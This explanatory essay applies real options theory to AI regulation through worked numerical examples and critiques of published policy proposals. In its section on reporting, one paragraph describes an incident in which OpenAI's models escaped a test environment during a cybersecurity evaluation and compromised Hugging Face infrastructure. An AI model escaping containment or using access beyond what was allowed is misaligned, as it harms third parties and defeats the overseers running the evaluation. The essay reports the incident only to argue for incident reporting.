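# When keeping options open backfires in AI policy decisions

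## What a real option is and when waiting is worth its price

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly action later, once more is known. A mining company has one when it leases land it hasn't yet dug, and so does a government with an unused power to ban a product. Economists took the idea from the options that investors trade on shares. Since the 1970s they have used it to work out when a firm should build a factory, and when a state should clear a forest or limit a pollutant. The central quantity is option value, which is what the freedom to decide later is worth compared with having to decide now.

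Governments and AI companies rely on this reasoning, usually without naming it, when they put off a rule until the risks are clearer or promise a safeguard only if a model proves dangerous. But while they wait, someone has to watch for the evidence, and people may be harmed. Real options theory gives the conditions under which waiting is worth these drawbacks, and those conditions are narrower than the everyday advice to keep one's options open suggests.

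### The parts of an option

A call option on a share gives an investor the right to buy the share at a fixed price. The investor buys if the share rises and lets the contract lapse if it falls, so a wider spread of possible prices makes the contract more valuable: the gains grow and the loss stays capped. Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, put this lopsided choice at the core of every real option as well. A regulator's power to impose a safety rule has the same parts as the share contract:

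| Part | Call option on a share | Power to impose a safety rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder | The investor who owns the contract | The agency with authority to act |
| Permitted action | Buying the share | Putting the rule into force |
| Cost of exercise | The price in the contract | What the rule costs firms and the agency |
| Holding cost | Dividends missed in the meantime | Monitoring, plus the harm people suffer while there is no rule |
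| Trigger | A high enough share price | A finding that the danger is serious |
| Expiry | The date in the contract | The point after which the rule would no longer be possible or worth its cost |

Exercising an option means taking the action it allows. The contract settles most of these entries for the share, but somebody has to work them out for the rule, and they can shift. Trigeorgis and Reuer observe that it is often unclear when a real option expires, because a rival's move may end the opportunity without notice, and that late bargaining can raise the cost of exercising it. They also distinguish real options from the looser habit of starting many small ventures and calling the result an "options approach". Without a right to take some particular later action, there is nothing to value. On related grounds, the strategy scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal doubt that every staged decision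 counts as a real option.

### From share options to public decisions

The finance economist Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in a 1977 article. The working paper behind it, *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1976), treated a firm's growth opportunities as call options on real assets, with the future investment as the exercise price. It argued that a firm in debt will pass up some investments that are worth their cost, because part of the gain would go to its creditors. The option's value therefore depends on how its holder will decide when the time comes, and Myers warned that with real assets the decision to exercise is "not trivial and automatic".

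The mathematics of timing came a few years later. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, whose journal version followed in 1986, began with a public decision: whether to build a canal through Everglades National Park. Building would damage the ecology for good, while a government that postpones the canal can change its mind any day. It should build, they concluded, only when the benefits exceed the costs by a margin. For a project with a fixed cost and benefits that drift at random, they derived the margin exactly. The government should build when the benefits reach ε/(ε − 1) times the cost, where ε is the positive solution of

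½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = ρ

Here α is the expected growth rate of the benefits, σ is their volatility and ρ is the discount rate. With no expected growth, a volatility of 20 percent a year and a discount rate of 4 percent, ε is 2, and it is best to wait until the benefits are double the cost. As volatility approaches zero, this multiple falls to one, which gives the ordinary cost-benefit rule of acting once the benefits match the cost.

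*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) describes a hypothetical factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will settle permanently at either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building today yields a net $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386 in today's money, so the flexibility is worth $86. A manager who builds at once because the $300 return is positive gives up that $86. If the factory cost less than $642, building at once would be better, because the sales lost during the year of waiting would outweigh the protection against a low price. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck brought this work together in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*.

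Environmental economists had reached a similar result. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues preserving nature when development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. They identified what became known as quasi-option value, the value of the information that decision-makers can still use because they have not yet taken the irreversible step. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If the forest proves valuable, keeping it for both periods yields 320, against 140 for keeping it now and farming later. If it proves ordinary, keeping it for both periods yields only 60, while farming later still yields 140. A government that waits to learn the forest's value can then pick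 the better course, which it cannot do if it clears the forest today.

### A rule that costs 100

Suppose an agency can impose a rule at an unrecoverable cost of 100. The rule saves 300 if the danger it addresses is serious and nothing if the danger is absent, and the two cases are equally likely. The agency can act now, or wait one period, learn the truth, and act only if the danger is serious. If it is serious, people suffer a harm h during the wait that an immediate rule would have prevented.

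Measured against never having a rule, the two courses are worth:

- **Act now:** ½ × 300 − 100 = 50
- **Wait, then decide:** ½ × (300 − 100 − h) = 100 − h/2

Waiting is better than acting now only if h, the harm during the wait, is below 100. If h is 40, waiting is worth 80, which is 30 more than acting now. If h is 120, waiting is worth 40, which is 10 less than acting now.

The trade is easy to see once the common parts drop out. By waiting, the agency avoids spending 100 on a useless rule half the time, which is worth 50 on average. It pays with the harm h the other half of the time. More generally, with a cost K and a probability p that the danger is serious, and so long as the rule is worth adopting today at all, waiting wins when

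(1 − p) × K > p × h

The 300 drops out of this comparison, so the severity of the danger affects the case for waiting only through the harm done during the wait, which is often greater when the danger is graver. The probability matters a great deal. At even odds, the agency can tolerate a harm of up to 100 while it waits, but only up to 25 if the danger is 80 percent likely to be serious.

With the same numbers, the option becomes worthless once h passes 200. Less than 100 of the original 300 is then left to save, so an agency that waited and then confirmed the danger would be right to do nothing, even though it would still have the legal power to act.

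They also separate two quantities that go by similar names. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental economists' quasi-option value and the option value of Dixit and Pindyck are the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they differ: quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has postponed, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to postpone, compared with the best choice available now or never. With h at 40, an agency that postponed without learning anything would get 30 (½ × 260 − 100). Learning raises this to 80, so the information is worth 50, while the freedom to wait is worth 30, the gap between 80 and the 50 from acting now. With h at 120, the information is still worth 40 to an agency that has postponed, but the freedom to wait is worth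 nothing, because acting now is better. A forthcoming study can be well worth having and still be no reason to wait for it. (The terms are slippery even in official guidance: the OECD manual ends up using "quasi-option value" for the net gain.)

### What has to hold for waiting to pay

The example assumes that the agency learns the truth on schedule, that the cost of the rule can't be recovered, and that the agency can still act a period later. Relaxing these assumptions shows how much the result depends on each one.

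If waiting reveals the truth only with probability λ, and otherwise leaves the agency to act on the old odds, then waiting is worthwhile only if the harm h is below 100 × λ. A 30% chance of an answer lowers the tolerable harm from 100 to 30, and with no chance of an answer, any harm makes waiting a loss. Fisher makes the more general point that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn by waiting.

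Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how society learns about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied a society that learns over time about the risks of a technology such as generative AI, and found that the best path of adoption is gradual. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumed that harms come to light only as people use the technology, and more reliably with wider use. In his model, society learns nothing by holding the technology back. If society can reverse adoption, a mildly pessimistic planner, who initially expects more harm than benefit, may still do best to adopt quickly and find out. Neither assumption fits every risk. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model will help someone write malicious code, but they can hardly reproduce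 the effects of ten years of widespread use on a labour market.

An agency can also pay to learn. In the base example, it should be willing to spend up to 50 on a study that settles the question at once, and such a study beats a period of passive waiting whenever it costs less than h/2. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) draws the corresponding distinction for companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company that only waits keeps its option but builds no skill, whereas a pilot project builds some and is the better choice exactly when that skill is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari is a venture investor and his result comes from a model rather than data on firms, but the distinction also applies to regulators, who can use a delay for testing and hiring or let it pass.

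The cost of the rule also has to be hard to recover. If repealing an unnecessary rule returned r of the original 100, acting now would be worth 50 + r/2, and waiting would be better only if h were below 100 − r. If repeal returned all 100, waiting would not be worth any harm. McDonald and Siegel reach the same conclusion for private investment, where waiting has no value if the investor can always get the money back.

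Finally, the action must still be available later. Suppose a court or a new legislature might remove the agency's authority during the wait. With h at 40, waiting is worth 80 if the authority survives and nothing if it does not, so the agency should act now if the chance of losing its authority exceeds 37.5 percent. McDonald and Siegel model this kind of uncertain expiry by letting the value of a project drop suddenly to zero. They find that a higher chance of the drop, like a higher interest rate, lowers the threshold for acting now. For a firm, the opportunity often disappears because a competitor takes it first.

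### Doing nothing can be irreversible too

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that a policy decision normally involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". People who invoke option value usually consider only the one they want to postpone. A rule against pollution makes firms buy equipment they cannot resell, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait for better information. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for many years and a dead lake may never recover, so a rule adopted today also has what he calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act even when ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the rule.

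The inequality from the base example includes both. Its left side is the chance that the danger is absent times a cost that nobody can recover. Its right side is the chance that the danger is real times h, the harm people suffer in the meantime. If someone could later repair that harm cheaply, h would be at most the cost of the repair, and delay would look better. If nobody could repair it, h would be the full loss.

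Whether the theory favours waiting or acting early depends on the case. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, notes that in environmental models the sunk cost of policy, together with political inflexibility, often outweighs the irreversibility of the damage, so waiting can be better even when the environment is at risk. The choice also depends on how fast we learn compared with how fast the damage happens. On climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is worth more when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon.

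In AI policy, it is not obvious which choice counts as waiting. An official can hold back a rule and keep the option to regulate later, or hold back a technology and keep the option to deploy it later. These are opposite policies, but advocates of either can say they are preserving flexibility. In Gans's model, when society cannot reverse the adoption of AI, even a planner who expects it to do more good than harm may hold adoption below its full rate at first, in case the news turns out bad. A government that delays its rules while companies deploy AI irreversibly keeps its own decision open but lets the companies make a permanent one. Leaving the outcome to default is therefore also a policy, and its downsides should be counted when deciding whether to wait.

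### Options that favour starting early

The option discussed so far is the option to defer, which is the right to take a costly step later. There are several other kinds of options, and some are reasons to begin sooner.

The option to stage splits a commitment into steps, each of which can wait for the results of the one before. Suppose the agency in the base example can start with a reporting duty that costs 20 and reveals whether the danger is serious, then complete the rule for the remaining 80 if it is. Full delay would mean a harm of 120, and the reporting duty would halve that. Waiting is then worth 40, the full rule 50, and the staged rule 60 (½ × (300 − 60 − 80) − 20). The first stage is worth its cost because it reduces harm during the wait and lets the agency avoid spending the other 80 if the danger turns out to be absent.

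The option to expand is the right to enlarge something that began small. Li, James and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options*, describe how firms make small investments in a foreign market that look unprofitable on their own, because a foothold lets them grow there later. Uncertainty raises the value of both the option to expand and the option to defer, but the two can conflict, because someone who waits may lose the chance to expand.

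The option to abandon is the right to stop and save whatever remains unspent. It makes starting easier to justify, because an investor who can sell the plant or halt a half-finished project risks less than one who must see it through. The option to resume is the right to restart after a halt. Its closest equivalent in the business literature is the temporary shutdown, in which a mine closes while prices are low and reopens when they recover. Li and colleagues treat the option to shut down temporarily as a substitute for the option to wait, since a firm that can stop cheaply risks less by starting. By the same reasoning, a regulator who can reliably halt a technology has a weaker case for keeping it off the market until every question is answered. The argument fails if the regulator couldn't halt the technology in practice, or if the harm would come too quickly for a halt to help.

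### Four instruments in AI policy

Four arrangements in AI policy rest on these options.

- A **conditional commitment** is a promise or rule of the form "if this is observed, we will do that", and its purpose is to keep the option to defer a costly safeguard until the evidence calls for it.
- **Staged licensing** grants permission step by step, each step depending on a review of the last, so that a regulator keeps the option to abandon a project before it reaches full scale.
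- A **compute reserve** is computing capacity that its owner keeps free, or can call back, for a purpose that may or may not arise, and it preserves the option to expand work such as safety testing at short notice.
- An **AI pause** halts some defined part of development or deployment for a time, as the open letter of 2023 asked laboratories to do for at least six months with systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it defers the next step while keeping the option to resume.

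## How to tell an option from a postponed decision

All four instruments postpone a decision, and they are worth having only if somebody later makes it. In the example of the rule that costs 100, the agency always did. If it instead confirms the danger but fails to act, because ministers hesitate or attention has moved on, the damage is the same as if it had lost its legal authority. With a harm of 40 during the wait, waiting is worthwhile only if the agency is at least 62.5 percent likely to act once it confirms the danger.

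The real options formulas assume this follow-through. In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Adner and Levinthal argued that nobody should assume it for many business ventures. The debate they started gives outsiders most of what they need to tell an option from a postponed decision.

### "Wait and see" and "act and see"

An investor who buys a share option pays a small sum and then only has to wait. Nothing the investor does in the meantime changes what the share is worth, and the investor can see its market price every day. On the date in the contract, the investor decides whether to use the option by comparing the market price with the price set in the contract.

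Adner and Levinthal call this situation "wait and see". They call the situation of a company developing a new technology "act and see". The company finds out whether the technology works by working on it, and the work changes the technology. Half-finished research has no market price, so managers have to estimate its value. There is usually no fixed expiry date either, and even if a rival takes one market, others may stay open. Trials of a strategy can also be impossible to repeat because they often change how customers and competitors react to the firm's next move, as Adner explains in Tuck School of Business' *How to Think About Experiments in Organizations*.

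Some investments closely resemble share options. A company that owns factories in two countries can shift production when relative wages change, and it knows beforehand what the shift would involve. Adner and Levinthal think option theory suits such cases, and licences to use an innovation, much better than it suits open-ended research.

They also insist that spending in stages doesn't create an option. A firm that replaces one large payment with ten small ones gains flexibility only if it can stop partway through. Likewise, the staged safety rule is worth 60, against 50 for the full rule at once, only if the agency always stops when it learns that there is no danger. If it instead spends the remaining 80 anyway with probability q, the staged rule is worth 60 − 40q, which is less than 50 once q passes 25 percent.

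### Why nobody can prove that a project has failed

Adner and Levinthal observe that one success proves a project can succeed, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Disappointing results, they write, "are not impossibility theorems". This reverses the philosopher Karl Popper's point that no number of confirming cases proves a general law. A missed milestone shows only that this team did not reach it by this date with this budget. More money might have been enough, or a different customer might want the product as it is.

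The trouble grows with the team's freedom to change direction. When the first plan fails, the team proposes a second that nobody had in mind when executives approved the money. The second plan may be good, but the test that would have ended the first no longer applies to it. Without an expiry date, the firm decides how long the option lasts, so stopping has to be negotiated. A vague end date also makes the project look more valuable on paper, because the formulas give a longer-lived option a higher value. Adner and Levinthal ask whether a drug company that started a research project on Monday consciously chooses on Tuesday to continue. It plainly doesn't, and the project continues by default.

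The same logic applies to a government that postpones a rule "until the evidence is sufficient." However many studies prove inconclusive, the next one might settle the matter. Unless the government has said what evidence would suffice, nobody can show that it has waited long enough.

### Holding the option and being the option

An executive who oversees twenty projects can lose one without much pain. Adner and Levinthal call this position "holding the option". The manager who runs the project is instead "being the option", because its end may damage the manager's career. The manager also seldom sees what else the firm could do with the money. The executive worries about tying up funds in projects that will fail, while the manager worries about killing one that would have succeeded. At one high-technology firm, staff had a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for termination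 but kept reprieving.

*Equity stakes and exit* (Elfenbein, Knott and Croson, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants with equity stakes stayed too optimistic and left too late, while those without stakes left at nearly the best time. In public bodies, the staff of a temporary inquiry know its subject best, but they have a similar stake in continuing because they lose their posts when it ends.

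### Stopping rules and what they waste

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is for a firm to preserve its freedom to stop a project by being rigid about nearly everything else, including which markets the project may try, which technical routes it may take, and what it must achieve by when. They predict that firms that actually use real options will abandon more projects than other firms, and abandon them earlier. They also expect these firms to give teams narrower mandates, hold formal go/no-go reviews and tolerate failure better. Scaling up in steps is weak evidence that a firm is using real options, because ordinary learning produces the same pattern.

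Few studies test the prediction directly. The closest evidence comes from *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Camuffo et al., 2024), which reports four randomised trials with 759 firms. Entrepreneurs who learned to treat their decisions scientifically dropped more of their ideas. They also tended to change direction a few times, while others did so repeatedly or never. The training didn't cover real options theory, so the result supports only the broader claim that disciplined testing makes people more willing to stop.

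Adner and Levinthal concede that strict limits can prevent useful discoveries. A drug that fails against one disease may work against another, and a team ordered to stop won't find out. They also doubt that a whole firm can bind itself this way, since a firm that discovers something valuable will rationally rewrite its own rules. Limits hold better when a higher level of the organisation imposes them on a lower one.

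In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, published in the same issue of the journal, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow called this view far too narrow. They counted four uses of the term "real option": the part of a firm's value that comes from growth opportunities, a particular project, a choice about a project, and a general way of thinking about strategy. They argued that Adner and Levinthal had restricted the second and ignored the rest. They added that abandonment is one of several sources of flexibility. For example, a power plant that can burn two fuels is worth more than a plant that burns one, even if nobody ever considers closing it.

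McGrath and colleagues object mainly that criteria written on the first day contain only what people knew then. They imagine an expedition that sails up an unmapped river looking for gold. The captain changes course as islands and waterfalls appear, and the gold turns out to lie nearer the coast than anyone expected, so the owners end up building a railway. A rigid plan would have missed this opportunity. Organisations can also stop a project in other ways, such as replacing the managers, announcing a spending limit or letting someone other than the founder evaluate it. When the builders of Denver International Airport gave up on their original plan for its baggage system, checking the project against earlier expectations was only one part of the process. McGrath and colleagues blame the famous corporate disasters on managers who failed to apply options reasoning with discipline.

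Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, replied that their critics had mistaken a strategic trade-off for an implementation problem. The easier a firm makes it to stop, the less room it leaves for surprises, and even a well-run, rational organisation has to choose between the two.

The narrow definition is more useful for judging public policy. Under the wide one, almost anything that leaves future choices open has option value, including doing nothing, so the label doesn't help distinguish good delays from bad ones. Some evidence also suggests that the benefits aren't automatic. McGrath and colleagues cite a study by Jeffrey Reuer and Michael Leiblein that found no reduction in downside risk among firms that expanded abroad, although options theory predicts one. But McGrath and colleagues' point about learning still holds. A government may be justified in revising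 a trigger if it does so openly and explains why.

### When staying put is rational

Holding on to a disappointing venture can be the right decision. Suppose a factory will lose 10 this year. Next year its market is equally likely to recover, which would make the factory worth 60, or not recover, in which case the owner will close it. Reopening a closed factory costs 50. Keeping the factory open is worth ½ × 60 − 10 = 20, while closing it now and reopening it if the market recovers is worth ½ × (60 − 50) = 5, so the owner should accept this year's loss. Jonathan O'Brien and Timothy Folta made this kind of argument in 2009 about firms deciding whether to leave an industry.

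Sunk costs can have a similar effect. Suppose a project needs two payments of 50 and, after the first, its expected return falls to 70. The project would not be worth starting at a total cost of 100, but it is still worth paying the remaining 50 to get 70. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation" in the presence of sunk costs. If the estimates keep getting worse, a firm can make a defensible decision at every step and still lose heavily overall.

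A late exit doesn't in itself reveal a failure to decide. Elfenbein and Knott (2015), in *Time to Exit*, tried to separate the causes of delay, using all US banks between 1984 and 1997. The timing of exits fit rational delay by banks that were still finding out how good they were, rather than an attempt to avoid the cost of re-entering. They traced the remaining delay to bias, with banks discounting bad news about their own profitability. The sensible delay and the biased delay look alike from outside, but the factory owner can at least say what they are waiting for and what will happen next year if it doesn't come.

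### When the signal is noisy

Even an unbiased decision-maker may misread the evidence. Standard theory deals with uncertainty about what an asset will be worth in future. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2018) adds uncertainty about what it is worth now. For example, a drug company that has finished its last clinical trial still has to work out what the data mean for future profits.

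An earlier version of their model, by Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2014), in *Real Real Options*, shows the mechanism. When the time comes to decide, the project has a true value s, but the firm observes only s + n, where n is random noise. It then updates its belief:

new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × observed value

The firm invests if its updated estimate of the value exceeds the cost of exercise. The weight it gives the signal, α, should be 1 if there is no noise and should fall as noise increases. In the simulations, uncertainty about the future raised the value of the option, as in the textbooks, and noise about the present lowered it. Firms made some bad investments and missed some good ones, and for the values the researchers chose, the missed opportunities cost more. Firms that updated too slowly did worse still. When the signal was perfectly clear and these firms gave it half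 the proper weight, their entire loss came from failing to exercise the option.

The safety rule behaves in much the same way. Let the agency wait one period, with a harm of 40, for a finding that is correct with probability r whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth

½ × r × 160 − ½ × (1 − r) × 100 = 130r − 50

A perfect finding gives 80, as before. A finding that is right 90 percent of the time gives 67. Of the 13 lost, 8 come from dangers the agency overlooks and 5 from needless rules. If the finding is right less than about 77 percent of the time, acting now is better than waiting.

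In the 2018 model, greater uncertainty can reduce the value of an option, so that committing to one course works better than staying flexible. This contradicts the usual advice and holds only under some conditions, mainly when the evidence is hard to interpret and the people interpreting it are biased, which is common in public policy. High uncertainty is a reason to wait only if later evidence will be clear enough to act on.

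### Waiting and trying

What happens during the wait also matters. Tewari gives a firm that is considering AI three choices: deploy it now, run a pilot, or wait a year and see how good the technology has become. Write k for the firm's own skill in using AI, M for the capability of next year's systems, I for the cost of deployment and δ for the discount factor. With the scale of the use case set to 1, waiting is worth

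δ × E[max(kM − I, 0)]

where E is the average over everything M might turn out to be. A pilot costs p and adds ℓ to the firm's skill, so it is worth

δ × E[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)] − p

In his illustration, k is 0.8, ℓ is 0.4, deployment costs I = 2, the pilot costs p = 0.12, the discount factor δ is 0.95 and today's systems have a capability of 1. If capability doubles, the firm that waited doesn't deploy, because it would spend 2 to earn 1.6. The firm that ran a pilot spends 2 to earn 2.4, and its gain of 0.4 is worth 0.26 today after discounting and subtracting the cost of the pilot. If capability M ends up below about 1.67, neither firm deploys, and the firm that ran the pilot loses the 0.12 it spent.

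More uncertainty about M raises the value of both running a pilot and waiting, so it can't by itself justify choosing the pilot. That choice depends on ℓ, which is close to zero if the pilot teaches the firm nothing it could use with next year's systems, even if it produces a polished demonstration.

The model assumes that the firm sees M clearly and then decides correctly, an assumption that Adner and Levinthal and Posen and colleagues question. To address this, Tewari advises naming the observable condition that turns a pilot into a deployment and the one that ends it. Otherwise, he warns, the pilot can become "a recurring cost center".

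### Seven questions for a policy that keeps options open

The debate yields seven questions to put to any such policy.

1. **What later action does it name?** "Reviewing the position" doesn't count, since a review only leads to another decision. Banning a product does.
2. **Who may take that action, and can they?** An agency can have legal power and no inspectors, or inspectors and no power. Trigeorgis and Reuer advise firms to assign teams to watch for triggers and to exercise major options. It helps if the people who decide don't depend on the programme for their jobs.
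3. **What signal would prompt it?** Because nobody can prove that more study is useless, the trigger has to say what evidence is enough. It should also be something that officials can measure with tolerable accuracy.
4. **By when?** Suppose the safety rule's harm builds up at 40 a year. Waiting t years for a certain answer is worth 100 − 20t, which beats acting now only for the first two and a half years. After five, the rule is no longer worth its cost even if the danger is real.
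5. **What happens if nobody acts?** Something always does, as with the drug company on Tuesday morning. Whoever benefits from the default has a reason to prolong the wait.
6. **What does holding the option cost, and who pays?** Salaries are the visible part. The harm that people suffer in the meantime is often larger and appears in no budget.
7. **What does anyone learn meanwhile?** The knowledge has to be capable of changing the decision, and somebody has to be gathering it.

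A policy that names no action, or gives nobody the power to take it, contains no option. If the trigger, the date and the default are missing, there may be an option, but nobody can tell when its holder has failed to use it. The last two answers determine whether the option is worth keeping.

### A commission and an inspectorate

A government worried about the effect of AI companion apps on schoolchildren could appoint a commission of experts to study the subject and advise on "appropriate measures". Or it could fund an inspectorate to decide, within a year, whether to ban sales of the apps to children under 16.

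| Question | Study commission | Inspectorate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Later action | "Appropriate measures" | A ban on sales to under-16s |
| Who can take it | Parliament, if it chooses to legislate | The inspectorate, under powers it already has |
| Trigger | None | Heavy users miss at least a fifth more school than similar pupils |
| Date | None | One year from its opening |
| If nobody acts | Sales continue | The ban takes effect |
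| Holding cost | A small budget, plus harm that nobody estimates | A larger budget, plus harm that inspectors estimate every quarter |
| Learning | A summary of existing studies | New attendance data, matched with company records |

In this example, the ban has the same costs and benefits as the safety rule, with harm of 40 a year. The commission costs 1 a year, takes four years to reach a correct answer, and reports to a government that acts on bad news half the time, so it is worth ½ × 20 − 4 = 6. If the inspectorate costs 5 and reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time, it is worth 67 − 5 = 62. An immediate ban would be worth 50, so the government should fund the inspectorate. If the commission were the only alternative to a ban, the government should impose the ban today.

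The commission loses almost all of its value because it has no set date and the government may not act on its answer, not because its budget is small. If it reached the same correct answer in one year and the government were certain to act, it would be worth 79, more than the inspectorate.

The inspectorate's narrow question also has a drawback. Its staff might find that the apps have little effect on attendance but collect children's private messages, a danger the trigger doesn't cover. If they widened the first inquiry to include it, the deadline would slip. They would do better to decide the attendance question on time and open a second case with its own trigger and date.

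## Waiting to regulate AI: the case for it and where it fails

Advocates of holding back AI rules usually reason straight from option value. The technology is changing quickly, nobody knows which dangers will prove real, and a government that waits can write a better rule later. For that conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

1. Uncertainty will shrink during the wait.
2. Rules adopted early are hard to undo.
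3. The harm people suffer in the meantime is tolerable.
4. The power to act will survive the wait, and somebody will use it.

Small doubts about these premises add up. In the example of the safety rule, with a harm of 40 during the wait, waiting is worth 80 and acting now is worth 50. If the evidence settles the question only 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth 60. If the government also fails one time in four to take the action it should, waiting is worth 45. Waiting would still be better with either doubt alone, but with both it is worse than acting now.

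### The plain case

Rinehart (2025) makes the case for waiting in *The Value of Waiting*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He starts from the "pacing problem", the widening gap between fast technology and slow law. He thinks that in a young market this gap is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise, though most people take it as a reason for legislators to hurry. He calls a regulator's unused authority a "regulatory real option", and thinks anyone valuing a new rule should weigh the flexibility lost by adopting it.

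Rinehart's best point, which concerns the third premise, is that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not someone uses AI to commit it. The more harm existing law prevents, the less a government loses by postponing a new law. Rinehart also admits that waiting makes planning harder for businesses, because they don't know what the rules will be. He suspects that this is why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps.

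His argument for the fourth premise is much weaker. He doesn't name any later action or any finding that would prompt one. On existential risks, he says detection matters more than prevention, but detection requires people who can examine a model before anything goes wrong, and most of the legal tools he lists apply afterwards.

Option theory can also support nearly the opposite advice. The Harvard working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) treats regulation itself as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be near-existential, then monitor the results and reopen their decisions as evidence comes in. On this view, a government can stay flexible through the way it writes a rule. Whether that works depends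 on the second premise, because an option to revise a rule is worth little if nobody ever uses it.

### Waiting while preparing

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) make a more careful case for waiting, in which governments avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it well "when and if" the need becomes clear. They assume that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

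Winter and Bullock differ from Rinehart in making the last assumption. If an agency needs three years to recruit testers and set up secure channels for company data, it can't use its legal powers competently during that time, however broad they are. They conclude that a government that starts preparing only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

Their measures are mostly ways of finding things out:

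- **Reporting.** A rule that the Biden administration proposed would have had developers of the most advanced systems tell the government about their safety tests and security. It lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock put the burden at about five companies sending an email every few months.
- **Whistleblower protection.** California's SB 53 gives special protection only to staff whose job involves catastrophic risk. A federal bill would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even when their employer has broken no law.
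- **Evaluation.** Congress would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models, into law and fund it properly.
- **Hiring.** Agencies would employ more experts than their current work requires, and could call up a "reserve corps" from industry in an emergency.
- **Updatable definitions.** California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its leading system. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the figure, while a regulator could have changed it directly.

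A July 2026 incident shows why reporting matters. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI told both the public and the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It also says that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events. OpenAI's disclosure doesn't prove that the law compelled it, but a regulator that expects such reports at least has someone ready to read them.

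Winter and Bullock answer four objections. The first is that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that reporting and testing are hard to abuse. They concede the second objection, that flexible agency rules give the public less say than statutes, but think an unprepared government is more likely to improvise something far less democratic. They take most seriously the third, the danger that a government will use its new powers to entrench itself or punish opponents. The fourth is that AI should be left to private governance. They reply that somebody still has to license the private regulators, and that an industry body can't force a company that breaks the rules to comply.

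Because of the third objection, Winter and Bullock leave expanded emergency powers out of their plan. Their current example is the US Department of War, which they think misused such powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The choice is defensible, but it leaves a gap in the strategy. Most of these measures give the government knowledge and staff, not the right to take particular actions. To act on what it learns, the government would often need new legislation from Congress. By Winter and Bullock's count, only 27 bills became law in 2023, and they call Congress "totally incapable" so far of legislating on AI. Of the seven questions to put to such a policy, they answer the one about learning very well but hardly address who may act.

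### How much preparation is worth

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on optionality. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of being useless, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify it a thousand times over.

At those odds, the benefit has to be at least 20 times the cost. A decent budget for a testing institute very probably meets that threshold. But "some positive impact" may be small, and the fortieth measure will add less than the first.

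A greater danger doesn't by itself make information more valuable. In the base example, a study that settles at once whether the danger is serious is worth 50. Suppose the rule would save 3,000 in the bad case instead of 300. Acting now is then worth 1,400 and deciding after the study is worth 1,450, so the study is still worth 50, though the case for acting now is far stronger. The study's value depends on the cost of a needless rule, because that is the cost it helps avoid. Winter and Bullock's argument for spending heavily on information therefore rests more on their belief that a bad rule would forfeit enormous benefits than on the size of the danger.

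Spending that makes the eventual response work better becomes more valuable in proportion to the harm at stake. If trained inspectors would raise the share of harm that a rule prevents from 60 to 80 percent, catastrophic stakes could justify a very large budget for them. That argument favours hiring and laboratory security over another study.

Political capital is limited, so a minister who spends two years getting a reporting law through parliament may have little left for the rule that the reports turn out to support.

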